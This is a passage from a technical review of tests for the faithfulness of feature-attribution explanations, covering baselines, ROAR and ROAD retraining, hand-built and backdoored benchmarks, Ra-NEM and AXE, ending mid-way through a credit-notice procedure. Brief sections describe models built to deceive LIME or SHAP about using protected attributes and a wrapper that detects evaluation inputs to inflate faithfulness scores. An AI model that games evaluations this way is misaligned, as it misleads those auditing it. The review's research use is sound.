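In real models too, a feature with a low score can still have an effect. Spieker and colleagues shifted features with scores close to zero and found that 26% to 33% of them still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than a tolerance. They suggest interactions as one reason. Another is that every feature, even the lowest-ranked, may matter to some extent. Not all of these cases are wrong zeros, because the measure also counts changes in the explanation.

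### Separating missing scores from zeros

The sparse attribution gets 3/5 on truthfulness although both of its scores are correct. An explanation that also claimed B, C and D had no effect would get 3/5 too. Testers can distinguish the two by reporting how many scores passed, how many failed and how many features had no score. These counts are 2, 0 and 3 for the sparse attribution, and 3, 2 and 0 for the explanation with explicit zeros.

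For RFT, a tester could count each unscored feature as 0 in the sum but still divide by the total number of features. The sparse attribution would then get (4 + 1.5) / 5 = 1.10, between the correct attribution's 1.28 and the 0.94 for explicit zeros. Dividing by the number of scored features would be a mistake because the shortest explanation would get the highest score. The sparse attribution would get 2.75, and an explanation that scored only A would get 4.

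## How much does the result depend on how features are removed?

When a test replaces a feature with a baseline value, the model's output depends on the replacement as well as on the loss of the feature. The altered input may be *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may have little to do with the missing feature. The replacement may also act as evidence for or against a class. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, altered random pixels in photographs and found that the predicted class often changed even when most of the content was still visible. In other tests, the predicted class of altered photographs became "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain".

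In the five-feature example, the baseline of 0 is neutral because it adds nothing to the model score. Suppose instead that every replacement also shifts the score by a fixed amount:

| Feature removed | Fall with a neutral replacement | Fall if each replacement lowers the score by 5 | Fall if each replacement raises the score by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 7 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | −3 |
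| D | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| E | −3 | 2 | −6 |

If each replacement lowers the score by 5, the observed falls equal the scores in the shifted attribution. Infidelity, measured with single-feature removals, would then be 0 for the shifted attribution and 25 for the correct one. C would appear to strongly support the output, although the model ignores it. If each replacement raises the score by 3, B appears to count against the output that it supports. The signed order stays the same in both cases, so a deletion test would still give the correct attribution the best result. With real models, the disturbance can differ between features, which can also change the order.

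### Rankings of methods change with the baseline

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They tried 11 baselines, including zero, the average colour, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of methods by deletion area depended heavily on the baseline, so a researcher could pick a baseline that favours a particular method. The ranking by insertion area was much more stable across baselines.

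The stability of insertion rankings across baselines does not make insertion more trustworthy. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was for the model by comparing its internal representation with those of known images. Out-of-distribution images contributed about 80% of the insertion score, while fairly normal images contributed about 80% of the deletion score. Because an insertion test starts from the baseline, it gives higher scores to attributions whose top-ranked pixels quickly make the image look normal, whichever baseline the tester chose. Insertion rankings were also less stable on a vision transformer. When the deletion score was subtracted from the insertion score, the resulting ranking of 12 methods still changed across 10 baselines.

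Even a linear model can produce such disagreements. With a baseline of zero, the best deletion order follows the features' contributions. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 raises every feature by 0.5 on average, so the best order depends only on the slopes. Picard and his co-authors conclude that the gradient is then optimal, but their proof seems to have a sign error. Raising a feature with a positive slope increases the score, so the lowest deletion area comes from the reverse of the gradient's order. In the five-feature example, the correct attribution has the best possible area (−1.4) with a baseline of zero, but the worst possible area (5.2 on average) with added noise, where the reverse order gets 1.8. Their broader conclusion, that the best attribution depends on the baseline, still holds.

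Some researchers argue that a baseline, the content that replaces removed features, should remove information without making the image strange. Existing baselines did one at the expense of the other. In the researchers' tests, the model still confidently assigned a class to most images made entirely of a baseline.

They therefore designed a separate baseline for each model. It is an image with a natural mix of coarse and fine detail, which they adjust until the model's final layer receives values as close to zero as possible. This gave a better balance between removing information and keeping the image normal. But the optimisation may not find the best image, and using different baselines makes models harder to compare. A better balance also doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is right.

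### One class may hardly react

A replacement can work well for one class and badly for another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, using four public time-series datasets, two neural-network architectures and five attribution methods. They replaced up to half the time points in six ways and also tried constants from −2 to 2. Their score is the average gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, so higher is better.

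They then subtracted a penalty equal to half the difference between the two classes' average scores. With equal numbers from each class, the result is simply the average for the worse class, which lets us recover both averages. These are the results for occlusion on one of the architectures:

| Dataset and replacement | Overall average | Worse class | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
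| FordB, zero | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| FordB, random noise | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.338 |
| Wafer, zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

On FordA, occlusion's good average comes entirely from one class. If 90% of the test cases came from the other class, the average would fall from 0.205 to 0.04, even with the same model and explanations.

Baer and colleagues suggest that a classifier may learn to associate a replacement value with a class. Replacing important points with that value then reinforces a prediction of that class instead of weakening it. Similarly, Carton and colleagues' classifier predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so removing words pushes the input towards a text that already gets this prediction. Zero was the average value of the data, but it was not always the most effective constant. On FordB, values around 0.5 worked best.

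The explanations themselves could also be worse for one class. To examine this, the same team planted patterns such as pulses and waves in artificial data, making them stronger or longer in class 1 (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*). The explanations located the pattern better in class 1 on seven of eight datasets, but the removal test favoured class 0 on six. Correlations between the two measures, calculated separately for each dataset and class, ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

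Some of the difference between classes is therefore real, and penalizing it may lower a test's score for detecting a real effect. The disagreement also doesn't show which measure is right. A network might use only the edges of a pattern, in which case a faithful explanation would not highlight the whole pattern.

### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared replacements for removed image patches on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing. Black patches had values ten standard deviations below the mean and white patches ten above, both outside the range of the test scans. A milder version used the lowest intensity in each scan.

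Their fourth option was *attention masking*. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, which exchange information through attention. Masking blocks attention to the selected patches, so they don't affect the rest of the computation and need no replacement value. The table gives deletion areas for a random order and four of the methods they tested. Lower values are better.

| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
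|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

Gradient Attention Rollout does slightly better than Grad-CAM with black patches, Grad-CAM does better with white and lowest-intensity patches, and the two tie when attention masking is used. Poolpol and her co-authors conclude that the ranking depends on the replacement, but the two methods differ by at most 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlap.

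The stronger result is that, with black patches, the best method beats a random order by only 0.009, compared with 0.176 under attention masking. All the areas in the black-patch column are close to one third, which is what the model's confidence averaged over the three classes would be if black patches made it give every scan the same prediction.

Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled option and the more reliable test. But a test that clearly separates methods may still rank them in the wrong order, and a model trained only on complete images may also produce odd outputs when patches are missing. Attention masking works only for models that use attention, and the evidence comes from one model with 57% accuracy.

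### Retraining the model on altered images

Another way to make the replacement familiar is to train a new model on inputs that contain it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called this procedure *ROAR*, for "remove and retrain":

1. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour.
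2. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
3. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A large fall is good, because it suggests that the attribution found pixels with information about the class.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.5%. Much of the information was therefore still available, so a drop in accuracy without retraining is poor evidence that a test has removed it. In an artificial dataset with 4 useful features out of 16, accuracy without retraining fell quickly even under the worst possible ranking, whereas with retraining it stayed level until the test had removed all 12 useless features.

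Common methods also scored differently under ROAR. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking. Two other methods did far better. One averages squared gradients over noisy copies of an image, and the other measures how much the gradients vary between copies.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and her co-authors created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total. ROAR also tests different models from the one that produced the explanations. If features A and B carry the same information and the original model uses only A, a retrained model can use B instead, so A seems unimportant. ROAR therefore measures what information remains in the data, which may not be what the original model used. Its result is an accuracy over a whole dataset, so it cannot check one applicant's explanation or whether a score has the right sign.

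### The shape of the removed region can reveal the class

Retraining can itself make a good explanation appear to fail. Suppose a model has to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so the test replaces it with a grey patch. The retrained model can use the patch's position to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high even though the object is gone.

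Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the shapes of the removed regions can leak a lot of information about an image's class. They trained a network on only these shapes, using images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It predicted the class with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

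Their alternative, *ROAD* ("remove and debias"), hides the shape by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot easily detect the estimates.

With a fixed replacement colour and retraining, removing the most relevant features first and removing the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings of the explanation methods (correlation −0.01). Using ROAD's estimates instead raised the correlation to 0.61, or 0.58 without retraining. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders), so Rong and her co-authors skip retraining. This cuts the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

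Some disagreements between the removal orders remain, and the estimates rely on neighbouring pixels being similar, which does not carry over to words or the entries on a loan form. Using bird photographs, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) demonstrated that neither ROAR nor ROAD completely removes the influence of the removed region's shape. Replacing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, but replacing one random rectangle of the same size left it with 28%. Neither choice uses any information about the model, yet the rectangle would score as a much better explanation under ROAR.

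They also blurred heat-maps, which makes the removed regions more compact. Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. They point out that blurring cannot add information about the model. It could still make a noisy ranking more accurate by averaging out errors, so the random rectangles are clearer evidence of bias. The bias may also explain part of the success of the two best methods in Hooker and colleagues' study, since both tended to remove whole objects.

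### Generating a realistic replacement

Image generators can fill a gap with something that looks natural. Cohen and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to redraw the highest-ranked 10% to 50% of an image as the classifier's second-ranked class. An explanation succeeds if the prediction changes to that class. Changes to unrelated classes, such as the jigsaw puzzle, no longer count. The explanation gets more credit if a new explanation of the altered image points to the redrawn area or to areas that already supported the second class.

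Each test was judged by how far real attribution methods scored from random maps, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ResNet-50, the distance was 0.49 with the new test, compared with 0.43 for blurring and 0.22 for the average colour. For a vision transformer, it was 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 for blurring. In a study with 22 participants, people overwhelmingly preferred the explanations favoured by the new test when the older tests favoured different ones, which is evidence that those explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful.

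The method is slow and covers only classes that the generator can draw recognisably, which left 661 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50. It also measures something different from a deletion test, because a region may be a convenient place to draw another animal even if the classifier had not relied on it.

Generators that fill gaps from the surroundings can also put back the feature that was removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation highlights the snow, but the generator replaces it with more snow, so the prediction doesn't change.

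### Repeating the test under several baselines

Since every replacement has drawbacks, a tester can check whether a conclusion depends on one of them:

1. Before seeing any results, choose at least three baselines of different kinds, such as the average value, an estimate from neighbouring features and values from another real input. For a transformer, include attention masking.
2. Run the model on an input made entirely of each baseline. If it confidently predicts a class, report results for that class separately.
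3. Recalculate any attribution that has its own baseline, such as integrated gradients, to match the test. Otherwise, a poor result may only mean that the explanation and the test compare the input with different references.
4. Run the test with each baseline and subtract the average result of several random orders.
5. Report the results for each baseline and class. Call one method better than another only if it wins under every baseline by more than the statistical uncertainty.

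To check whether the sign of a feature's importance score depends on the baseline, the tester can remove the feature using each baseline and see whether the output always moves in the same direction. If it doesn't, the explanation should state which baseline the sign refers to.

In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had lower average deletion areas than the other methods with all four replacements. But with black patches the margins were within the statistical uncertainty, so neither method could yet be called better under this strict rule. Anyone who excluded black patches because they barely separate any method from a random order would have to justify that choice without referring to which method it favours. Agreement between baselines is also weaker evidence if they all make the input unnatural in similar ways, as the stable insertion rankings on ResNet50 show.

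## How can a faithfulness test itself be checked?

Several baselines can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement between them is only indirect evidence that a test works. A direct check needs two explanations of the same prediction and independent knowledge of which one is more accurate. The test passes if it rates the more accurate one better. Researchers rarely have this knowledge for real models, so they create it by comparing real explanations with random scores, building models whose workings they know, or damaging a good explanation on purpose.

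### Random scores are a low bar

Diagnosticity, which Zhao and Aletras used to compare their soft tests with the ordinary ones, is a check against random scores. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found in *F-Fidelity* that an older removal test can fail this kind of check, sometimes rating completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. They blame altered inputs that look nothing like the training data. Their test therefore fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, and never removes a larger share of an input than the fine-tuning did. If the fine-tuning removed up to 10% of each image and an explanation covers 40%, the test removes at most a quarter of that area, chosen at random.

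In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) built MetaQuantus, a toolkit for checking tests. It changes the input or the model's weights. Changes too small to affect the prediction should barely affect the test's result, while disruptive ones should affect it a lot. The toolkit doesn't edit the explanation's scores, because without a correct attribution nobody can verify how much worse an edit has made them. Hedström and colleagues accept that this measures whether a test is consistent, not whether it measures faithfulness.

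A test can pass a random-score check and still miss serious errors. For example, the shifted attribution has a much better deletion area than a random order, even though it has wrong signs.

### AttributionLab: a network with hand-set weights

Many researchers train a model on artificial data in which they know what determines the label, and treat those features as the correct explanation. But the model may have learned something else. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre, so an explanation that highlighted all the relevant objects would have matched the data but not the model.

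The same doubt affects *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which measures how much attribution goes to features that are pure noise in the data. It counts only correctly classified cases, because the noise features may have caused the mistakes. However, its model fitted the training data perfectly, including examples with randomly wrong labels, so the model may have used the noise features in correctly classified cases too.

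Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand. Their main network identifies the most common colour among the patches in an image. One part detects a fixed list of colours, and another counts the pixels of each. The network outputs probabilities that add up to 1, so pixels of the predicted colour raise that colour's probability and pixels of competing colours lower it. Background pixels have no effect. The researchers therefore know whether each pixel's importance score should be positive, negative or zero.

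They score an explanation by its precision (the share of its total attribution that falls on the right pixels) and its recall (how fully it covers those pixels, after scaling the scores to between −1 and 1). The F1 score combines the two, and a method needs at least 0.5 to pass. They calculate it for positive scores, for negative scores, and for all scores without their signs. In our example, with zeros for the features that the sparse attribution leaves out, the results are:

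| Attribution | F1, positive scores | F1, negative scores | F1, signs ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Shifted | 0.71 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Sparse | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The shifted attribution fails only on the separate score for negative values. The correct attribution scores less than 1 because the formula treats all relevant features as having the same effect, which is true of AttributionLab's pixels but not of our features.

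DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when the researchers ignored signs but failed on both positive and negative scores. It found the coloured patches but gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background, a nearly black grey. LIME's result depended on the algorithm that divided the image into regions. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) also scored positive and negative contributions separately on an artificial model. Two gradient-based methods had good precision for positive pixels but poor precision for negative ones.

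Zhang and colleagues then used the known answer to check three faithfulness tests. They ranked the explanation methods by each test and by the true F1 score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They did this twice, once without and once with extra random connections that made the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might.

| Network's reaction to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
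|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar colours made the insertion ranking almost unrelated to the true one. Sensitivity-n, which uses the sizes of the scores, did best in both cases. The true ranking used only positive scores, though, so even a result of 0.81 doesn't show that a test detects errors in negative ones. A hand-built network also differs from a trained one. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a failure in AttributionLab as a warning about a method, but don't treat a pass as proof that the method is faithful elsewhere.

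### BackX: a planted cause

Yang and colleagues use a trained network but plant a cause for its predictions. In their BackX benchmark, they create backdoors by adding a trigger to some of the training images, changing those images' labels to a chosen target class and retraining the network. They then take an image containing the trigger and restore the clean version of the pixels that an explanation ranks highest. They measure how far this moves the network's output back toward its output for the clean image, which they treat as the correct answer.

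Suppose the target class scores 10 with the trigger, 2 without it and 4 after the repair. Then (4 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 25%, of the trigger's effect remains. Yang and colleagues also measure how far the true class's score recovers. An explanation based on adversarial attacks might pick pixels that weaken the target class without restoring the true one.

The replacement pixels come from the same photograph, so the repaired image stays similar to those the network was trained on, and the shape of the repaired region reveals little about the target class. Yang and colleagues score BackX 3.5 out of 4 on their own criteria for a reliable benchmark, and the alternatives between 2 and 3. They acknowledge that the repair can still produce images somewhat unlike the training data.

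Zhang and colleagues' objection to trained networks also applies to BackX, because the network may use only part of the trigger. If so, one of BackX's measures, the share of the trigger's pixels that an explanation finds, would penalise an explanation for correctly leaving out the unused pixels. The prediction after the repair is better evidence in that case. BackX also can't check negative scores, because it has no pixels known to count against a prediction.

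### Damaging a good explanation

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, made explanations worse by known amounts and recorded how often each of six metrics rated the undamaged version as better. They turned each explanation into curves that show how a feature's score depends on its value, such as the contribution of income at each income level. Then they added noise to the curves, or shuffled the scores along them so that a low income might get a high income's score. The table shows the share of correct choices, averaged over 13 datasets, where guessing would give 0.5.

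| Metric | Moderate noise | Strong noise | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Selbæk and Hammer's own test | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Stability under small input changes | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

One test adds up an explanation's curves to predict the model's output on new inputs, and a good explanation gives accurate predictions. Two other metrics, sparseness and complexity, measure how concentrated the importance scores are. Noise tends to inflate a few scores, so explanations damaged by noise usually did better on both metrics than the originals. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes Fake-CAM, a wildly wrong heat-map that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics.

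Infidelity rated the shuffled explanation better about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer suggest this is because shuffling preserves the sizes of the scores, and infidelity mainly tests size. Another possible cause is a mismatch of the kind described earlier, because the scores were contributions, but their infidelity test used Gaussian noise, which tests slopes.

Selbæk and Hammer also warn about a tempting test for SHAP that would predict the output for a new input by averaging the summed SHAP scores of similar inputs. SHAP scores always add up to the model's output minus its average output, so an invented list of scores with the same total would do equally well. Damaging the individual scores while keeping their total would reveal this flaw, because the test result would not change.

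Selbæk and Hammer degraded explanations in steps, as did Zheng and colleagues, but neither group studied wrong signs or omissions separately. Shuffling changes some signs but also changes sizes, and Zheng and colleagues define all scores as non-negative. The closest work to an omission test is Li and colleagues' study of soundness and completeness, which removed attribution from good explanations. No published study seems to reverse signs, insert false zeros and drop features, then compare how the common tests respond.

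The five-feature example suggests what such a study might find. Infidelity is calculated here by removing one feature at a time, and the deletion areas are averaged over ties.

| Damage to the correct attribution | Deletion area (low is good) | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Infidelity (low is good) | Truthfulness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.4 | 1 | 0 | 5/5 |
| Reverse E's sign | 0.6 | 0.39 | 7.2 | 4/5 |
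| Set E to zero | −0.7 | 0.88 | 1.8 | 4/5 |
| Drop B and fill the gap with zero | −1.2 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 4/5 |
| Add 5 to every score | −1.4 | 1 | 25 | 2/5 |

All four tests detect the first three kinds of damage, but deletion and correlation miss the constant shift. Faithfulness correlation did best in Selbæk and Hammer's experiment because random noise disturbs the pattern of the scores. A constant shift leaves that pattern intact, so a damage test should include systematic errors as well as random ones. It also needs a starting attribution known to be correct, which a hand-built model provides, because reversing a sign that was already wrong would improve the explanation.

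### Optimising the test directly

If a test measures faithfulness well, an explanation designed to do well on it should be faithful. In October 2026, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* introduced Ra-NEM, a method that optimises the insertion and deletion areas directly. It trains a second network to score pixels, while the classifier it explains stays unchanged. Each training step has three parts:

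1. The scoring network gives every pixel a score.
2. The program picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels and replaces the others with zeros, noise or a blurred copy of the image.
3. It adjusts the scoring network so that the classifier gives its original prediction a higher probability on the altered image.

Each k is one point on the insertion curve, so the average over random values of k approximates the area under the curve. Selecting the top k pixels has no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged. The program therefore adds random noise to the scores before ranking them and uses a smooth approximation of the selection to compute the gradient.

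The researchers trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 photographs and tested it on 1,000 others with four image classifiers. Its average score, the insertion area minus the deletion area, was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on the other, 0.139 behind RISE. The researchers suspect that it sometimes focuses on the wrong area because it predicts the scores for a new image instead of optimising them for that image.

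They also varied the replacement for missing pixels on one classifier:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The scores vary a lot, but the order of the methods stays the same. The researchers infer that the ranking is stable and that Ra-NEM's results generalise. However, Ra-NEM was trained on the same three types of replacement, which weakens this evidence. The researchers also found that Ra-NEM's explanations change little when the input is slightly noisy, and change almost completely when the classifier's weights are randomised. The second result makes it unlikely that the method merely outlines the main object, but neither result measures faithfulness.

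#### Is the optimum the most faithful ranking?

If faithfulness means that keeping the high-ranked features preserves the prediction and removing them weakens it, then by definition no ranking can be more faithful than the one with the best areas. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that faithfulness metrics can themselves count as explanation methods, since an algorithm defines them. In our example, the ranking with the best areas is also the correct one.

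Even so, this reading supports only claims about order, because the shifted attribution reaches the same optimum as the correct one. The researchers also state that the size of Ra-NEM's scores does not represent changes in the classifier's output.

There may also be no single best order. Suppose feature A adds 2 to the output, while B and C together add 5, but only when both are present. The best single feature is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking puts the best set first at both sizes. Insertion and deletion can also conflict, as in Hama and colleagues' three-feature model. Ra-NEM's training always keeps the highest-ranked pixels, whereas an ordinary deletion test removes them. The Ra-NEM paper treats the insertion and deletion curves as equivalent, but its formula for deletion removes the lowest-ranked pixels first.

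The other reading applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains that a score may track quality well among methods that weren't designed to maximise it, but may not do so among newer methods that are.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised an explanation method's faithfulness score without changing its explanations. They added to a text classifier a program that detects whether the input is a complete text, only the words an explanation selected, or only the remaining words. The program leaves the output for complete texts unchanged, but gives the predicted class a probability of 1 for the selected words and 0 for the remaining words. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention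 weights from 0.18 to 0.89. The comprehensiveness of randomly selected words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 without the program.

Ra-NEM can't cheat this way because it doesn't change the classifier. But it could learn to select pixels that the classifier recognises against a blank or blurred background, even if they matter less in the complete photograph. People can also cheat without a new explanation method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) points out that faithfulness metrics have at least three settings to choose, which people can use to manipulate the results.

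Ra-NEM would score high under either reading, so its scores cannot show which one is right. Better evidence would come from running it on a network that is hand-built or has a planted backdoor, or from testing it with a replacement not used in its training. Its main experiments include none of these tests.

### AXE: a test without altered inputs

Rawal and colleagues object to every test that depends on altered inputs. As with infidelity, the choice of alterations and error measure determines which explanation scores best. With Gaussian noise and squared error, for example, LIME scores best, according to them. In their view, such tests favor one explanation method and don't independently measure quality.

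Their alternative, *AXE*, uses only real inputs. It takes the n features with the largest absolute scores, finds the k real cases most similar on those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match the prediction being explained. If an explanation attributes a rejection to income and card balance, the model should also have rejected most applicants with a similar income and balance.

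AXE was tested on ten models built to deceive LIME or SHAP. Each model based its decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but caused the explanation method to attribute them to a harmless feature. AXE rated the correct explanation above the misleading ones for all ten models, with scores of at least 0.955 against at most 0.765. A test that perturbs the important features failed on three models, and one that perturbs the unimportant features failed on seven.

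This is good evidence against relying on artificial inputs when someone may have tampered with the model. However, a feature can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. If card limits closely follow income and the model uses only income, AXE will also give a good score to an explanation that names the card limit.

AXE can also penalise an explanation for crediting a feature the model uses. Suppose one measurement contains a signal plus noise, another contains only the noise, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The second measurement, known as a suppressor variable, can't predict the output by itself, so AXE would give a poor score to an explanation that ranked it first. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticises removal tests for making methods that credit suppressors look faithful. But crediting the suppressor is correct as a description of what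 the model uses, because the output changes when the second measurement does.

Selbæk and Hammer argue against judging explanations with flexible predictors, because such a predictor can learn relationships from the data that the explanation doesn't contain. AXE takes only a set of feature names from the explanation and gets everything else from the data, so reversing every sign in the explanation would not change the result. For the diabetes patient described at the start, AXE gave SHAP a score of 1.0 and integrated gradients 0.8, and Rawal and colleagues conclude that SHAP's explanation is the most useful. But the two methods disagreed about whether the patient's body mass index counted for or against the diagnosis, and SHAP's higher score isn't evidence of which sign is right.

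## Which test fits which use of an explanation?

A test can support only the claim that it checks. Anyone choosing a test therefore needs to know what the explanation claims.

Shanklin and colleagues built a framework around this idea in November 2026. They start from the earlier four-feature model, for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different attribution first. Any two of these tests rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the reversals occur even when no feature counts as evidence against the output.

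The framework splits a test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness uses one altered input and counts a fall in the score as good. AOPC also counts falls as good but averages them over many removal steps. OpenXAI's test of important features adds noise to the top-ranked ones and counts rises as well as falls. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight tests in this form and sorted them into three groups:

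| What the explanation claims | Tests | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| The scores predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | Predicted and observed changes agree |
| The output depends on the selected features | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, OpenXAI's test of important features | Altering those features changes the output |
| The selected features are enough, or the others don't matter | Sufficiency, insertion area, OpenXAI's test of unimportant features | The output stays high or doesn't change |

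The eight do not include truthfulness or RFT, so the table has no group for claims about signs alone.

### Different claims or unreliable tests?

Other researchers have drawn harsher conclusions from such disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study in which Miró-Nicolau and co-authors called some fidelity metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin's group also cites Tomsett and co-authors, who in 2020 applied reliability checks from psychological testing to metrics for heat-maps and found that the metrics did not measure the same thing.

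Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why the tests differ. The tests might be poor measurements of a single quantity, in which case the remedy would be a better test. Researchers might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or they might share one idea and make it precise in different ways. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the third reason. All eight tests use the model's outputs to judge an explanation, but nobody can call a list of scores accurate until it is read as a definite claim, and the same list can be read as several different claims.

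Every result for the four-feature model is exact, so its tests disagree without any measurement error. This example can't establish how much of the disagreement on real models has the same cause. AttributionLab gives an example of measurement failure. The insertion test's ranking of methods became almost unrelated to the true ranking once the network reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, even though the claim being tested had not changed.

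A tester can separate the two causes by keeping the claim fixed and varying only the settings that aren't part of it. The claim that a heat-map found the bird doesn't involve the colour of the patches, so if the ranking of methods changes with that colour, the test is unreliable for that claim. But a lender who explains why it refused an applicant instead of approving them is comparing that applicant with approved ones, so changing the comparison group changes the claim. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of baseline can be either part of the claim or a setting outside it.

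Their framework also allows tests that match no sensible claim. A deletion test that removes features in order of attribution magnitude meets all the framework's formal conditions, yet in the five-feature example it rates the shifted attribution above the correct one. It is hard to think of a use for which that rating would be right. Anyone who defends a test by saying it checks a different claim should therefore state the claim and show that a correct explanation would pass the test.

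### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply the framework to adverse action notices, which US lenders send when they refuse credit. A lender must give the principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of this duty. Apart from the rules on accuracy and omission described earlier, several points in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* affect how to test the reasons:

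- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The notice need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.
- If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the notice must name it.
- If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. An attribution of the model score would explain the wrong decision, however faithful it was.

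A notice can leave out the direction of a factor, so the applicant has to infer it. Every factor listed as a reason for refusal should have counted towards refusal, so listing it implies a positive score, even though the score isn't printed. Leaving a factor off the list implies that it was not a principal reason.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

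1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Group closely related features into factors, such as all the measures of overdue accounts.
3. Switch the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values in every possible order, and average each factor's effect on the log-odds of default. This version of the Shapley calculation is called *B-Shap*. With five factors, it needs 32 runs of the model.
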